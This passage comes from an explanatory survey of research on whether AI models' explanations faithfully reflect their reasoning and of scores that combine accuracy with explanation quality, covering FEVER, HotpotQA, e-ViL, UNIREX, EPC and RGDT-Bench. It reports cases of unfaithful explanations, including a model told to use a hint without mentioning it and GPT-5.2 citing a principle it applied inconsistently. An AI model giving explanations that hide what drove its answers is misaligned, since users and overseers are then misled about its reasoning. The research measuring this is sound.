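*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured simulatability in 18 models, including some of the most capable available in January 2026. Each model received a short description of, for example, a patient, classified the patient as having heart disease or not, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The two descriptions came from real patient records that differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement in these predictions that the explanation produced.

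- Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The first column of the table gives the models' own accuracy on the six datasets that have true answers. The other columns also include a seventh dataset, of moral dilemmas.

| Model | Own accuracy | Guesses right without explanation | Guesses right with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
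| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 49% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 58% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 55% | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 39% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 53% | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 50% | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
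| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

The gain rises with each increase in model size in the Qwen family, but it levels off after 4 billion parameters in the Gemma family and shows no clear trend among the proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability.

Accuracy predicts the gain even less well. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.09. Without the three models that have fewer than 2 billion parameters, it is about −0.5, so the more accurate models tended to have smaller gains. This negative correlation is weak evidence because it comes from 15 models in five families, and these tasks don't measure ability well. A few facts about an employee aren't enough to predict reliably whether they will quit, and the 27-billion-parameter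 Gemma model was less accurate than two smaller ones.

The gain also depends on how predictable a model was without explanations. With explanations, the other models predicted Claude Opus 4.5 and the largest Qwen model equally well, at 81.4%, but Claude's gain was lower because it was easier to predict without them.

Explanations from capable models can still be badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues found that, after reading the explanation, all five observers guessed wrongly in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% of cases for the larger and proprietary models they list. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

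### Right and wrong answers from the same model

The studies so far compare one model with another. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) instead compares answers from the same model to see whether a chain of thought is more faithful when it leads to a correct answer.

The researchers first had a language model map which steps in a chain of thought justify which later ones. Suppose a model writes "10 × 6 = 60", "7 × 6 = 42" and "17 is prime", then answers that 17 × 6 = 102. Only the first two steps support the answer. They then measured how much the answer's probabilities depend on each kind of step.

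- S = the shift in probabilities when the model sees the question and the supporting steps, compared with the question alone
- O = the further shift when it sees all the other steps too
- Answer unfaithfulness = O / (O + S)

If S is 1.9 and O is 0.1, the score is 0.05, meaning that 5% of the answer's dependence on the text is on steps that don't justify it. A similar average over all the steps gives a score for the whole chain. A separate inefficiency score measures how much of the dependence is on steps that never lead to the answer, such as the remark about primes.

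To check the measure, Liu and colleagues gave a model its own earlier answer, said an "expert" had endorsed it, and told the model not to mention the hint. Qwen3-30B's answer unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2. The rest of the chain became no less faithful, as expected if the model used the hint mainly for its final answer.

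They then tested five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows the largest model's results, including those on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when a model assigns all the probability to one answer. The paper compares right and wrong answers using Cliff's δ, which converts to an AUROC as (δ + 1) / 2.

| Qwen3-30B | MATH | Omni-MATH-2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
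|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between answer unfaithfulness and uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AUROC for detecting wrong answers by answer unfaithfulness | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| AUROC for detecting wrong answers by whole-chain unfaithfulness | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Unfaithful answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong, but they were consistently more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across all the models and datasets. The two findings are compatible because a wrong answer can have low uncertainty. Inefficiency had no consistent link with correctness or uncertainty, and deleting the steps that did not lead to the answer usually changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

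Some of the link with uncertainty may come from the score's formula. If the supporting steps already make an answer almost certain, the other steps have little left to change, so the score will tend to be low. But Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern with a quite different measure. Explanations improved the observers' guesses by 11.9 percentage points when the model had declared high confidence, 10.2 for medium and 4.5 for low. This pattern held for all the proprietary models but not for all the open ones. The low-confidence answers were correct more often than the high-confidence answers, 68% against 57%.

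Liu and colleagues also showed that training can make a model more accurate but less faithful. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 75.7% to 78.2% but raised whole-chain unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%. When they deleted the steps that led nowhere and rewarded the model for relying on supporting steps, accuracy reached 78.8% and unfaithfulness was 18.3%, still slightly higher than before any training. On Omni-MATH-2, the same method improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

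### Do faithful explanations improve accuracy?

More faithful explanations might also make models more accurate when people put worked examples with explanations into a prompt, as they often do to help a model answer new questions. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, using four models, six tasks and six examples per prompt. They chose examples whose explanations, written by the model itself, scored highest on one of two faithfulness tests.

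Choosing the most faithful explanations by either test raised average accuracy by about 0.01 over the 0.706 from random choice. But on school mathematics problems, choosing by the second test raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 0.37 and lowered Mistral-7B's by 0.41. Choosing the least faithful explanations by that test lowered average accuracy by 0.04, entirely because of the mathematics problems. On the other five tasks, it raised accuracy by nearly 0.03 on average.

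The experiment is a weak test of faithfulness. The two tests disagreed on about half of the explanations. The examples were questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers had it explain the correct answer, so the explanations don't describe how it reached its own answer. Choosing different explanations also meant choosing different example questions, which could itself affect accuracy.

### Which disagreements are real

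The studies differ in how they define faithfulness and in what they compare it with. The table includes the same-answer test from the previous section.

| Study | What counts as faithful | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | The heatmap varies with the prediction | Accuracy of small image networks | Weaker link in the best networks |
| Bentham and colleagues | The answer changes when the model can't write out its reasoning | Accuracy of language models | Falls |
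| Siegel and colleagues | The explanation mentions inserted words that changed the answer | Accuracy and size of language models | Rises |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's edit changes its own answer | Size of language models | Rises |
| Mayne and colleagues | The explanation helps others predict the model | Accuracy and size of language models | Rises with size among small models, then no clear trend |
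| Liu and colleagues | The answer depends on the steps that justify it | Correctness of individual answers | No consistent link |

Bentham and Siegel measured different properties, although their findings seem to contradict each other most sharply. Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the text to describe what influenced the answer. As the earlier multiplication example showed, a model can describe a calculation correctly without needing the written steps. Causal faithfulness could therefore fall while explanatory faithfulness rises as models improve.

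The result from Liu and colleagues is also compatible with the studies of size, because a new model could be more accurate and more faithful than its predecessor even if its own right and wrong answers were equally faithful. In FaithCoT-Bench, annotators judged reasoning unfaithful far more often when the answer was wrong, which looks inconsistent with Liu and colleagues' result. But the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, and they looked for visible faults such as skipped steps, which don't necessarily make an answer depend on the wrong parts of the text.

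Siegel and Mayne come closest to disagreeing. Both studied whether an explanation reveals what affects the model's answer, and both had accuracy figures for models of many sizes. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with accuracy, while the figures from Mayne and colleagues show almost no relation. The range of models may explain the difference, since a steep rise among weak models can produce a strong overall trend even if the strongest models no longer improve. The tasks may also matter, because accuracy on common-sense questions reflects a model's ability fairly well, while accuracy at guessing who will quit a job does not. Running the word-insertion test on the newest models would help show whether the trend continues or levels off.

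## How can both qualities be combined in one score?

A joint score lets people rank systems that differ in both accuracy and explanation quality. Benchmark designers have proposed several formulas, and two of them can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Much of the disagreement comes from how the formulas score a correct answer with a bad explanation and a wrong answer with a good one.

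### Two systems under five rules

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions, and an evaluator counts an explanation as good if it is faithful.

| | Correct, good explanation | Correct, bad explanation | Wrong, good explanation | Wrong, bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **System B** | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A is right far more often than B, which answers only half the questions correctly. But B describes its own reasoning accurately on nine questions, including four of the five it gets wrong.

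| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/10 = 0.50 | A |
| Good explanations over all items | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 | B |
| Conditional score | 6/9 = 0.67 | 5/5 = 1.00 | B |
| Gated score | 6/10 = 0.60 | 5/10 = 0.50 | A |
| Average of the first two rows | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |

The gated score equals accuracy multiplied by the conditional score (0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 for A). It therefore gives B no credit for its four faithful explanations of errors, and B would still score 0.50 if all four had been misleading. It also treats a correct answer with a bad explanation like a wrong answer, so A gets no credit for three of its correct answers.

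Wrong answers can raise the conditional score. If A had answered wrongly on the three questions it explained badly, its conditional score would have risen from 0.67 to 1.00, and its accuracy would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.60.

The average gives credit for everything, but somebody has to choose the weights. A wins if accuracy counts for more than three sevenths of the total, or about 43%, and B wins if it counts for less. We can't tell from the ten questions which weight is right.

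### The FEVER score

The FEVER score, from automated fact-checking, is an early gated score. *FEVER* (2018) is a dataset of claims that a system has to label as supported, refuted or "not enough info", using sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. For the first two labels, an answer counts as correct only if the system also returns correct evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a public competition on the dataset, ranked its entrants by this rule. A claim earns one point if both conditions hold:

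- The label is right.
- The system returned at least one complete set of evidence, or the right label is "not enough info".

A complete set is a minimal group of sentences that together support or refute the claim. If annotators found several such sets, any one of them is enough, but part of a set receives no credit.

Each label applies to a third of the test claims, and "not enough info" claims are exempt from the evidence requirement, so a program that always gives that answer scores 33.33%. A system that labels every claim correctly but always misses one sentence of the evidence gets the same score. The competition's scoring software also reported label accuracy and the precision and recall of the evidence, which would distinguish the two.

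Extra sentences don't stop a set from being complete, so the condition tests recall and ignores precision. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor that adds tables to the possible evidence, explains why it kept precision out of its score. Annotators are unlikely to have marked every sentence that could settle a claim, so precision would penalise a system for finding good evidence they missed. The benchmark instead limits a system to five sentences and 25 table cells per claim. It also applies the evidence condition to every claim, which removes the exemption.

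Within those limits, padding does not lower the score. A system that is sure of two sentences can add its next three guesses, and a person checking the claim then has to read all five.

### HotpotQA's joint exact match and joint F1

Yang and colleagues introduced two joint scores for HotpotQA. Joint exact match is 1 if the answer and the set of supporting sentences both match the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. Joint F1, which takes three steps to calculate, gives partial credit.

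1. Joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
2. Joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
3. Joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Answer precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and answer recall is the share of the reference's words that the system produced. The evaluator calculates joint F1 for each question and then averages the scores.

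The question about Ghanzi from the first section shows how these rules compare with FEVER's. Annotators marked two sentences as evidence for it. The answer is assumed to be correct in every row.

| Evidence returned | Complete-evidence rule | Joint exact match | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked sentences | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both marked sentences and three others | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| One marked sentence and one other | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

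The last row shows what the real system returned. If its answer had shared no words with the reference, every score would be zero, however good the evidence. Joint F1 is therefore also gated by the answer, but a partly correct answer allows partial credit for the evidence.

Joint F1 is not the product of the answer F1 and the evidence F1, even for a single question. Suppose the correct answer is "Thom Yorke" and a system answers "Yorke". The system's answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

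- If it returns one of two marked sentences and nothing else, its evidence also has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Joint precision is 1, joint recall is 1/4, and joint F1 is 0.40.
- If it returns both marked sentences and two irrelevant ones, its evidence has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. Joint precision and joint recall are both 1/2, and so is joint F1.

The answer F1 and the evidence F1 are both 0.67 in each case, so their product is 0.44 in each. However, the formula gives an answer that is too short a higher score with too much evidence than with too little, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

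Averaging over questions creates another difference, because good answers and good evidence may tend to occur together. Yang and colleagues tested a baseline system in two settings. In one, it received ten paragraphs per question, two of which contained the evidence. In the other, it searched the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The table also includes a more recent system from *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025), which uses one language model to choose paragraphs, a second to choose sentences within them and a third to answer from those sentences.

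| System and score | Answer | Evidence | Product of the two | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ten paragraphs, exact match | 45.46% | 22.24% | 10.11% | 12.04% |
| Baseline, ten paragraphs, F1 | 58.99% | 66.62% | 39.30% | 41.37% |
| Baseline, all of Wikipedia, exact match | 25.23% | 5.07% | 1.28% | 2.63% |
| Baseline, all of Wikipedia, F1 | 34.40% | 40.69% | 14.00% | 17.85% |
| Bactrainus, exact match | 75.07% | 65.93% | 49.49% | 51.73% |
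| Bactrainus, F1 | 89.01% | 89.63% | 79.78% | 79.70% |

For the baseline, every joint score is higher than the product of the average answer and evidence scores. When the baseline had to search Wikipedia, it got both the answer and the evidence exactly right about twice as often as it would have if the two were independent. This makes sense, since a search that misses the right articles ruins both. For Bactrainus, the joint F1 is almost identical to the product, so multiplying the two averages would have been a good approximation, but confirming that required scoring each question.

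The three exact-match figures also determine how often a system gets both parts exactly right, only one or neither. Bactrainus got both right on 51.73% of questions, only the answer on 23.34%, only the evidence on 14.20% and neither on 10.73%. So its evidence was exactly right for 69% of the questions it answered exactly and 57% of the others. Some of those others are correct answers in different words, which exact match counts as wrong. The F1 figures don't provide this breakdown, because a joint F1 of 80% could mean that a system is slightly off on every question, or that it is perfect on four fifths of them and scores zero on the rest.

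Exact match also has a weakness, because people disagree about which sentences count as evidence. For 1,000 questions, Yang and colleagues compared the original crowd worker's answer and evidence with those of at least three other workers, using whichever matched best. The original workers scored 82.55% on joint F1 but only 52.30% on joint exact match. Bactrainus is already close to that joint exact match score, although the two results come from different sets of questions, and Barati and colleagues chose their best configuration on the same questions they report. Above this level, a higher score may partly reflect how well a system guesses the annotators' habits.

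Multiplying the scores for the two qualities still lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in the other. In a comparison by Barati and colleagues, Bactrainus scores 0.46 points lower than Beam Retrieval, an earlier system, on evidence F1 but 3.97 points higher on answer F1, which puts it 2.16 points ahead on joint F1. Unlike an average, multiplication gives a system zero for a question if it scores zero on either part.

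Neither joint score tests whether the system used the evidence it returned. The baseline reads all its paragraphs when it answers, whichever sentences it selects. The model that answers for Bactrainus receives only the selected sentences, but it may have already memorised the answer. Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two language models that Barati and colleagues adapted for this role, had an answer F1 of 41.85% before any adaptation when given only the questions. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of the benchmark by the same researchers, gives memorised facts as one reason to measure answers and evidence jointly. A joint score catches a system that has memorised the answer but can't find the evidence, but not one that has memorised the answer and finds the evidence separately. User studies of HotpotQA systems have tested a different question, whether people benefit from higher scores.

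### e-ViL's product of accuracy and explanation quality

FEVER and HotpotQA compare evidence with a reference. This comparison works less well for free-text explanations, because "she has a big smile" and "her team just scored" can both explain why a girl in a photograph is happy. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers, therefore relies on human ratings. It defines three scores.

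- S_T is the score on the task, which is accuracy or a close relative of it.
- S_E is the average rating of the explanations that accompany correct answers.
- S_O = S_T × S_E

S_E is a conditional score, and S_O is the matching gated score. The benchmark includes S_O so that a model can't win by producing a few good explanations and neglecting the task.

For each model and dataset, the designers drew 300 questions that the model had answered correctly and had three people rate each explanation. The raters first answered the question themselves, and the designers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The raters then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes" (1 point), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0).

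The benchmark compared four models on three datasets. VQA-X has questions about everyday photographs, and VCR has questions about film stills that take common sense to answer. In e-SNLI-VE, the model judges whether a sentence is true of an image.

| Model | VQA-X: S_T | S_E | S_O | e-SNLI-VE: S_T | S_E | S_O | VCR: S_T | S_E | S_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 20.6 |
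| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 28.6 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 72.0 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 36.4 |
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 | 79.5 | 68.9 | 54.8 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 45.5 |

The designers' own model, e-UG, came first on every score, but the ranking of the other models depends on which score is used. On VQA-X, RVT had the second-best explanations but the worst overall score. On e-SNLI-VE, ranking by S_O instead of S_E reverses the order of the three weaker models.

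On all three datasets, S_O ranks the four models in the same order as S_T, so the explanation ratings did not change the rankings. S_O is a product, so the factor with the larger proportional differences influences it more, and here that was often the task score. On VCR, the task score ranged from 39.0 to 69.8, while the explanation ratings ranged from 52.7 to 65.1. The ratings still affect the size of the gaps between models' S_O scores, and four models are too few to show that the two orders would usually agree.

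S_E also compares models on explanations for different sets of questions, a problem its designers acknowledge. A weak model may get only the easy questions right, and those may also be the easiest to explain. In the example above, B's conditional score of 1.00 covers five questions and A's 0.67 covers nine. If A also answered B's five questions correctly, its conditional score on those five could be anything from 0.40 to 1.00, depending on how many of its three bad explanations were for those questions.

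Comparing the models only on questions that all of them answered correctly would fix this, but *e-ViL* argues against it because the sample would be limited to questions that the weakest model could answer, and every new model could change the sample. *e-ViL* instead shuffled the questions once and took the first 300 that each model answered correctly, which makes the samples overlap as much as possible.

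They also assume, "for now", that any explanation of a wrong answer is false. This is reasonable if an explanation is an argument that the answer is correct, because an argument for a false conclusion has failed in some way. But a report of what the model did can be true even when the answer is wrong, as with the mistyped income in the first section.

The ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. RVT received little information about the images, yet raters preferred its explanations on average to those of PJ-X and FME. The designers attribute this to GPT-2, the language model that writes RVT's explanations, which is good at producing convincing text. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, notes that *e-ViL* has no faithfulness component and proposes three measures. One compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with the parts that influence the explanation.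 The other two adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to free text. In tests on altered versions of e-UG, these two did not reliably agree with the first, so anyone adding faithfulness to the product would still have to decide which measure to trust.

### UNIREX's normalised relative gain

Multiplying is natural when every score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) wanted to combine scores that don't fit this pattern. They trained text classifiers together with a component that highlights the most influential words, and measured each system's comprehensiveness, sufficiency, agreement with annotators' highlights and performance on the task. Lower is better for sufficiency, and the other scores typically fall in different ranges.

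Their solution, normalised relative gain, rescales each score by the best and worst results among the systems compared.

- Normalised relative gain = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

The composite score averages three numbers, one each for faithfulness, plausibility (measured by agreement with annotators) and task performance. On each, the best system gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The three numbers have equal weight unless the user has reason to change the weights.

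A system's score therefore depends on which other systems are in the comparison. The next table applies the rule to A and B, using accuracy and good explanations as a share of all items. Systems C and D are new, and neither does better than A or B on either measure.

| Systems compared | A's composite | B's composite |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C (accuracy 0.1, good explanations 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
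| A, B and D (accuracy 0.5, good explanations 0) | 0.83 | 0.50 |

With only A and B, each system is best at one thing and worst at the other, so they tie. Adding C stretches the accuracy scale, which makes B's low accuracy look less serious, while adding D stretches the explanation scale and does the same for A's poor explanations. Adding a system that nobody would choose can therefore determine which of the others wins.

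Rescaling can also magnify trivial differences. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues compared four versions of a UNIREX classifier that got their highlights in different ways. Accuracy ranged from 92.97% to 94.05%, while agreement with annotators ranged from 20 to 100 on a 100-point scale. After normalisation, the accuracy gap of about one point would count as much as the 80-point gap in agreement, even though accuracy varied by up to 1.8 points between training runs. They report raw scores for experiments like this one, which compare only some of the systems, and use the composite only for their main results.

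In those results, the best version of UNIREX beat existing methods on the composite by an average of 32.9% across five datasets. Another version, trained to match annotators' highlights but not to be faithful, shows how high scores on some qualities can offset a low score on another in an average. Among the systems trained on annotators' highlights, it had the worst faithfulness and the best plausibility and task performance. Its composite was still well above those of all the existing methods in that group, and only slightly below those of the UNIREX versions trained for all three qualities. Someone choosing by the composite alone could pick a system whose explanations look right but reveal little about the classifier.

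The composite also can't show how often a good explanation accompanies a correct answer, because it combines averages over the whole dataset. Separate averages have the same limitation.

### Does the Explainability-Performance Coefficient reward accuracy?

The Explainability-Performance Coefficient (EPC) doesn't reward a model for being accurate, although its name suggests a joint score. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) extends a measure that the same researchers proposed the year before. The measure takes a feature attribution and tests how well the model performs with different parts of the input missing.

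1. Rank the features of each input from least to most relevant, according to the explanation.
2. Neutralise the least relevant *k*%, for example by replacing them with an average value, and measure the model's performance. Call this P_keep, because the most relevant features are still there.
3. Restore them, neutralise all the other features instead and measure performance again. Call this P_drop.
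4. Divide the difference by P, the model's performance on the complete inputs.

The result is

EPC(*k*) = (*k* / 100) × (P_keep − P_drop) / P

Suppose a model is 90% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 81% when the least relevant 80% of features are neutralised, and to 27% when the other 20% are neutralised instead. Its EPC(80) is 0.8 × (0.81 − 0.27) / 0.90 = 0.48. A second model is 60% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 54% and 18% in the same two tests. Its EPC(80) is 0.8 × (0.54 − 0.18) / 0.60, which is also 0.48. The scores are equal because dividing by P cancels the difference in accuracy.

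The 2026 paper combines the values for all *k* into one number, the EPC score. This is approximately a weighted average of (P_keep − P_drop) / P, with more weight on large values of *k*, where only a few features remain. The score can exceed 1, the value Oliva and Lago-Fernández expected to be nearly ideal. P_keep can't exceed 1 and P_drop can't be negative, so the upper limit is 1/P, which rises as the model gets worse.

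The effect is visible in their results for three networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks differ only in their activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. The explanations come from Integrated Gradients.

| Activation function | Accuracy | Highest possible EPC score (1/P) | EPC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Sigmoid | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
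| Tanh | 0.53 | 1.89 | 1.77 |

The network that misreads almost half the digits has by far the highest score. Oliva and Lago-Fernández explain that neutralising features can make a weak model more accurate, because some of those features were pushing it towards the wrong digit. This network's score of 1.77 means that P_keep averaged at least 0.94, so the deletions must have corrected most of its mistakes. An explanation of why the network chose a wrong digit would tend to preserve the mistake, so the explanations were probably calculated for the correct digit. If so, they used information that the network's own predictions didn't contain.

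Removing the division would not make EPC a satisfactory joint score. Multiplying the last column by accuracy gives 0.91, 0.93 and 0.94, which still ranks the worst network first by a small margin.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández say that EPC scores are comparable only between explanation methods applied to the same model. P is constant for a given model, so it can't affect the ranking of those methods. EPC is then a perturbation test of faithfulness, much like the tests in earlier sections that measure a drop in accuracy, and the "performance" in its name refers to the performance that remains after deletion.

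They tested whether methods with higher EPC scores also agree better with people. For film reviews, they counted how often each word was among the five most or five least relevant in a review, and compared the result with AFINN, a list of English words that people have rated from very negative to very positive. Integrated Gradients had the highest EPC score (0.92) and the highest correlation with the word ratings (0.65). The other three methods had EPC scores of 0.79 or 0.80 and correlations between 0.58 and 0.61. The two rankings match, but two of the four methods are mathematically equivalent in this test, so the agreement is based on three distinct methods.

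For photographs, they compared five methods on the MobileNet classifier and checked how many of the most relevant 1% of pixels fell inside a box people had drawn around the main object. The EPC score depended heavily on how they neutralised pixels.

| Method | EPC score, pixels set to zero | EPC score, pixels blurred | Top pixels inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.05 | 0.41 | 70% |
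| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 | 71% |
| Integrated Gradients, one step | −0.05 | 0.68 | 79% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 | 78% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 65% |

Grad-CAM ranks first if the evaluator sets pixels to zero and last if the evaluator blurs them. Oliva and Lago-Fernández prefer blurring because zeroing scattered pixels creates sharp edges that confuse the classifier. Grad-CAM avoids most of these edges because it highlights whole regions. With blurring, the EPC scores follow the human boxes closely.

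This agreement supports EPC as a measure of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the same parts of an image as people do, and one of the paper's examples shows that it sometimes doesn't. In a photograph of a parachutist, the pixels Grad-CAM rated most relevant were all in the blue sky outside the box. When the classifier received only those pixels, it still classified the picture as a parachute with 96% confidence.

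## How often does a correct answer come with a deficient justification?

In recent benchmarks, between 8% and 77% of a language model's correct answers came with a deficient justification. The range is wide partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because researchers disagree about what makes a justification deficient. Some count missing grounds, while others count shortcuts or false statements.

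These benchmarks measure reference agreement, not faithfulness. They compare what a model writes with grounds fixed in advance or, in mathematics and physics, with a standard for a sound argument.

### A claim rejected for the wrong reason

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two responses correctly reject a claim. One rejects it because of a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because it falls outside the coverage. The responses are equally accurate, but a claimant who received the first explanation could point to the waiver and reasonably expect to be paid.

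The benchmark covers decisions that depend on written rules, in four kinds of task:

- whether a policy applies to someone's situation
- whether a contract supports a given statement
- what an administrative rule implies for a particular case
- whether a proposed basketball transaction complies with the rules

Some prompts contain only the relevant rules and facts, while others also include misleadingly similar passages or longer stretches of the original document. Six models answered each of 904 prompts 16 times, producing 86,784 responses.

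Zhao and colleagues call the stated support for a decision its warrant. For each case, they wrote a reference warrant from the source material, listing the conditions to judge, the rules and evidence behind each judgement, and how the judgements combine. A language model then extracted the claims from each response without seeing the reference, and a fixed program ran five checks.

- **Rule use:** each judgement rests on the rules that govern it.
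- **Condition:** the response states every required judgement, and each agrees with the reference.
- **Evidence:** the supplied facts support those judgements.
- **Aggregation:** the response combines all the required conditions correctly, for example by requiring all of them or accepting any one.
- **Outcome:** the final decision is right.

A warrant is complete if it passes all five checks against at least one accepted reference. Since the last check is about the decision itself, completeness is a gated score. The main result is the gap among correct answers:

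- Gap = correct responses with an incomplete warrant / correct responses that the program could check

If 80 of 100 responses are correct and 60 of those 80 have complete warrants, the gap is 20 / 80, or 25%. This is one minus the conditional score of 60 / 80, and it is not the same as the 20-point difference between accuracy (80%) and completeness (60%).

| Model | Accuracy | Complete warrants | Gap among correct answers | Gap without the aggregation check |
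|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
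| **Average** | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The more accurate the model, the smaller the gap. The gap averages 40.2% across all six models, but about 29% without the two DeepSeek models, which get fewer than half the decisions right.

Failures of rule use contributed most to the gap, and 35.9% of the incomplete warrants failed at least two of the first four checks. When the researchers told the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the average gap fell by only 2.0 percentage points with free prose and 1.3 with a structured form. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

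### Short arguments that count as incomplete

Some of these incomplete warrants are good arguments. Suppose a benefit is only for low-income residents over 60, and the applicant is 45. "You are 45, so you do not qualify" proves the decision, but it counts as incomplete if the reference also requires judgements about residence and income. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their label measures coverage of the reference, which is stricter than asking whether the argument is sufficient.

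The last column of the table can still count short, valid arguments as deficient, because it ignores the aggregation check but keeps the condition check, which requires every judgement in the reference. So 40.2% is not the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning, and the published rates don't show how much of it consists of such arguments.

Three experts independently reviewed a balanced sample that included every test case, and their combined verdicts matched the automatic labels on 87.08% of responses (a kappa of 0.739). Using their labels instead changed the gap by less than 2 percentage points on each task. This is good evidence that the program applies the definition properly, but it doesn't settle whether the definition is too strict, which depends on the reader. A refused applicant who fails two conditions but hears about only one may fix that one, reapply and fail again. An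 official who only has to know that the refusal was lawful may need only one.

### Can other models spot the gaps?

Zhao and colleagues tested eighteen existing evaluators: fifteen language models acting as judges and three reward models, which are trained to score responses. They gave none of the evaluators the reference warrants, but they told the judges that a response had to state all the required grounds, even if one ground alone decided the case.

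GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest AUROC for telling complete warrants from incomplete ones on a mixture of right and wrong answers, at 70.54%. On correct answers alone, its AUROC fell to 55.99%. The best evaluator on those answers, the larger DeepSeek model, reached 57.26%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. As with the detectors of unfaithful reasoning in an earlier section, much of the performance on mixed answers may come from detecting wrong answers.

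The judges also tended to approve incomplete warrants. Among correct answers, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 98.39% of the complete warrants but only 10.45% of the incomplete ones.

The researchers then trained a reward model on their own labels. It reached 69.24% among correct answers, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained on whether the decision was right. Against the experts' labels, it scored 66.84%. At the threshold they used, however, it still caught only 33.56% of incomplete warrants. Part of its advantage may come from learning which grounds these references usually list, which an outside judge has to guess.

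Training on warrants made less difference when the task was to choose the best of 16 responses. A response picked without scoring had a complete warrant 51.0% of the time. Choosing with the model trained on correct decisions raised this to 59.5%, and the model trained on warrants raised it to 60.7%. Most of the improvement came with selecting for correctness, which helps because a wrong decision can't have a complete warrant.

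### Evidence chains in scientific papers

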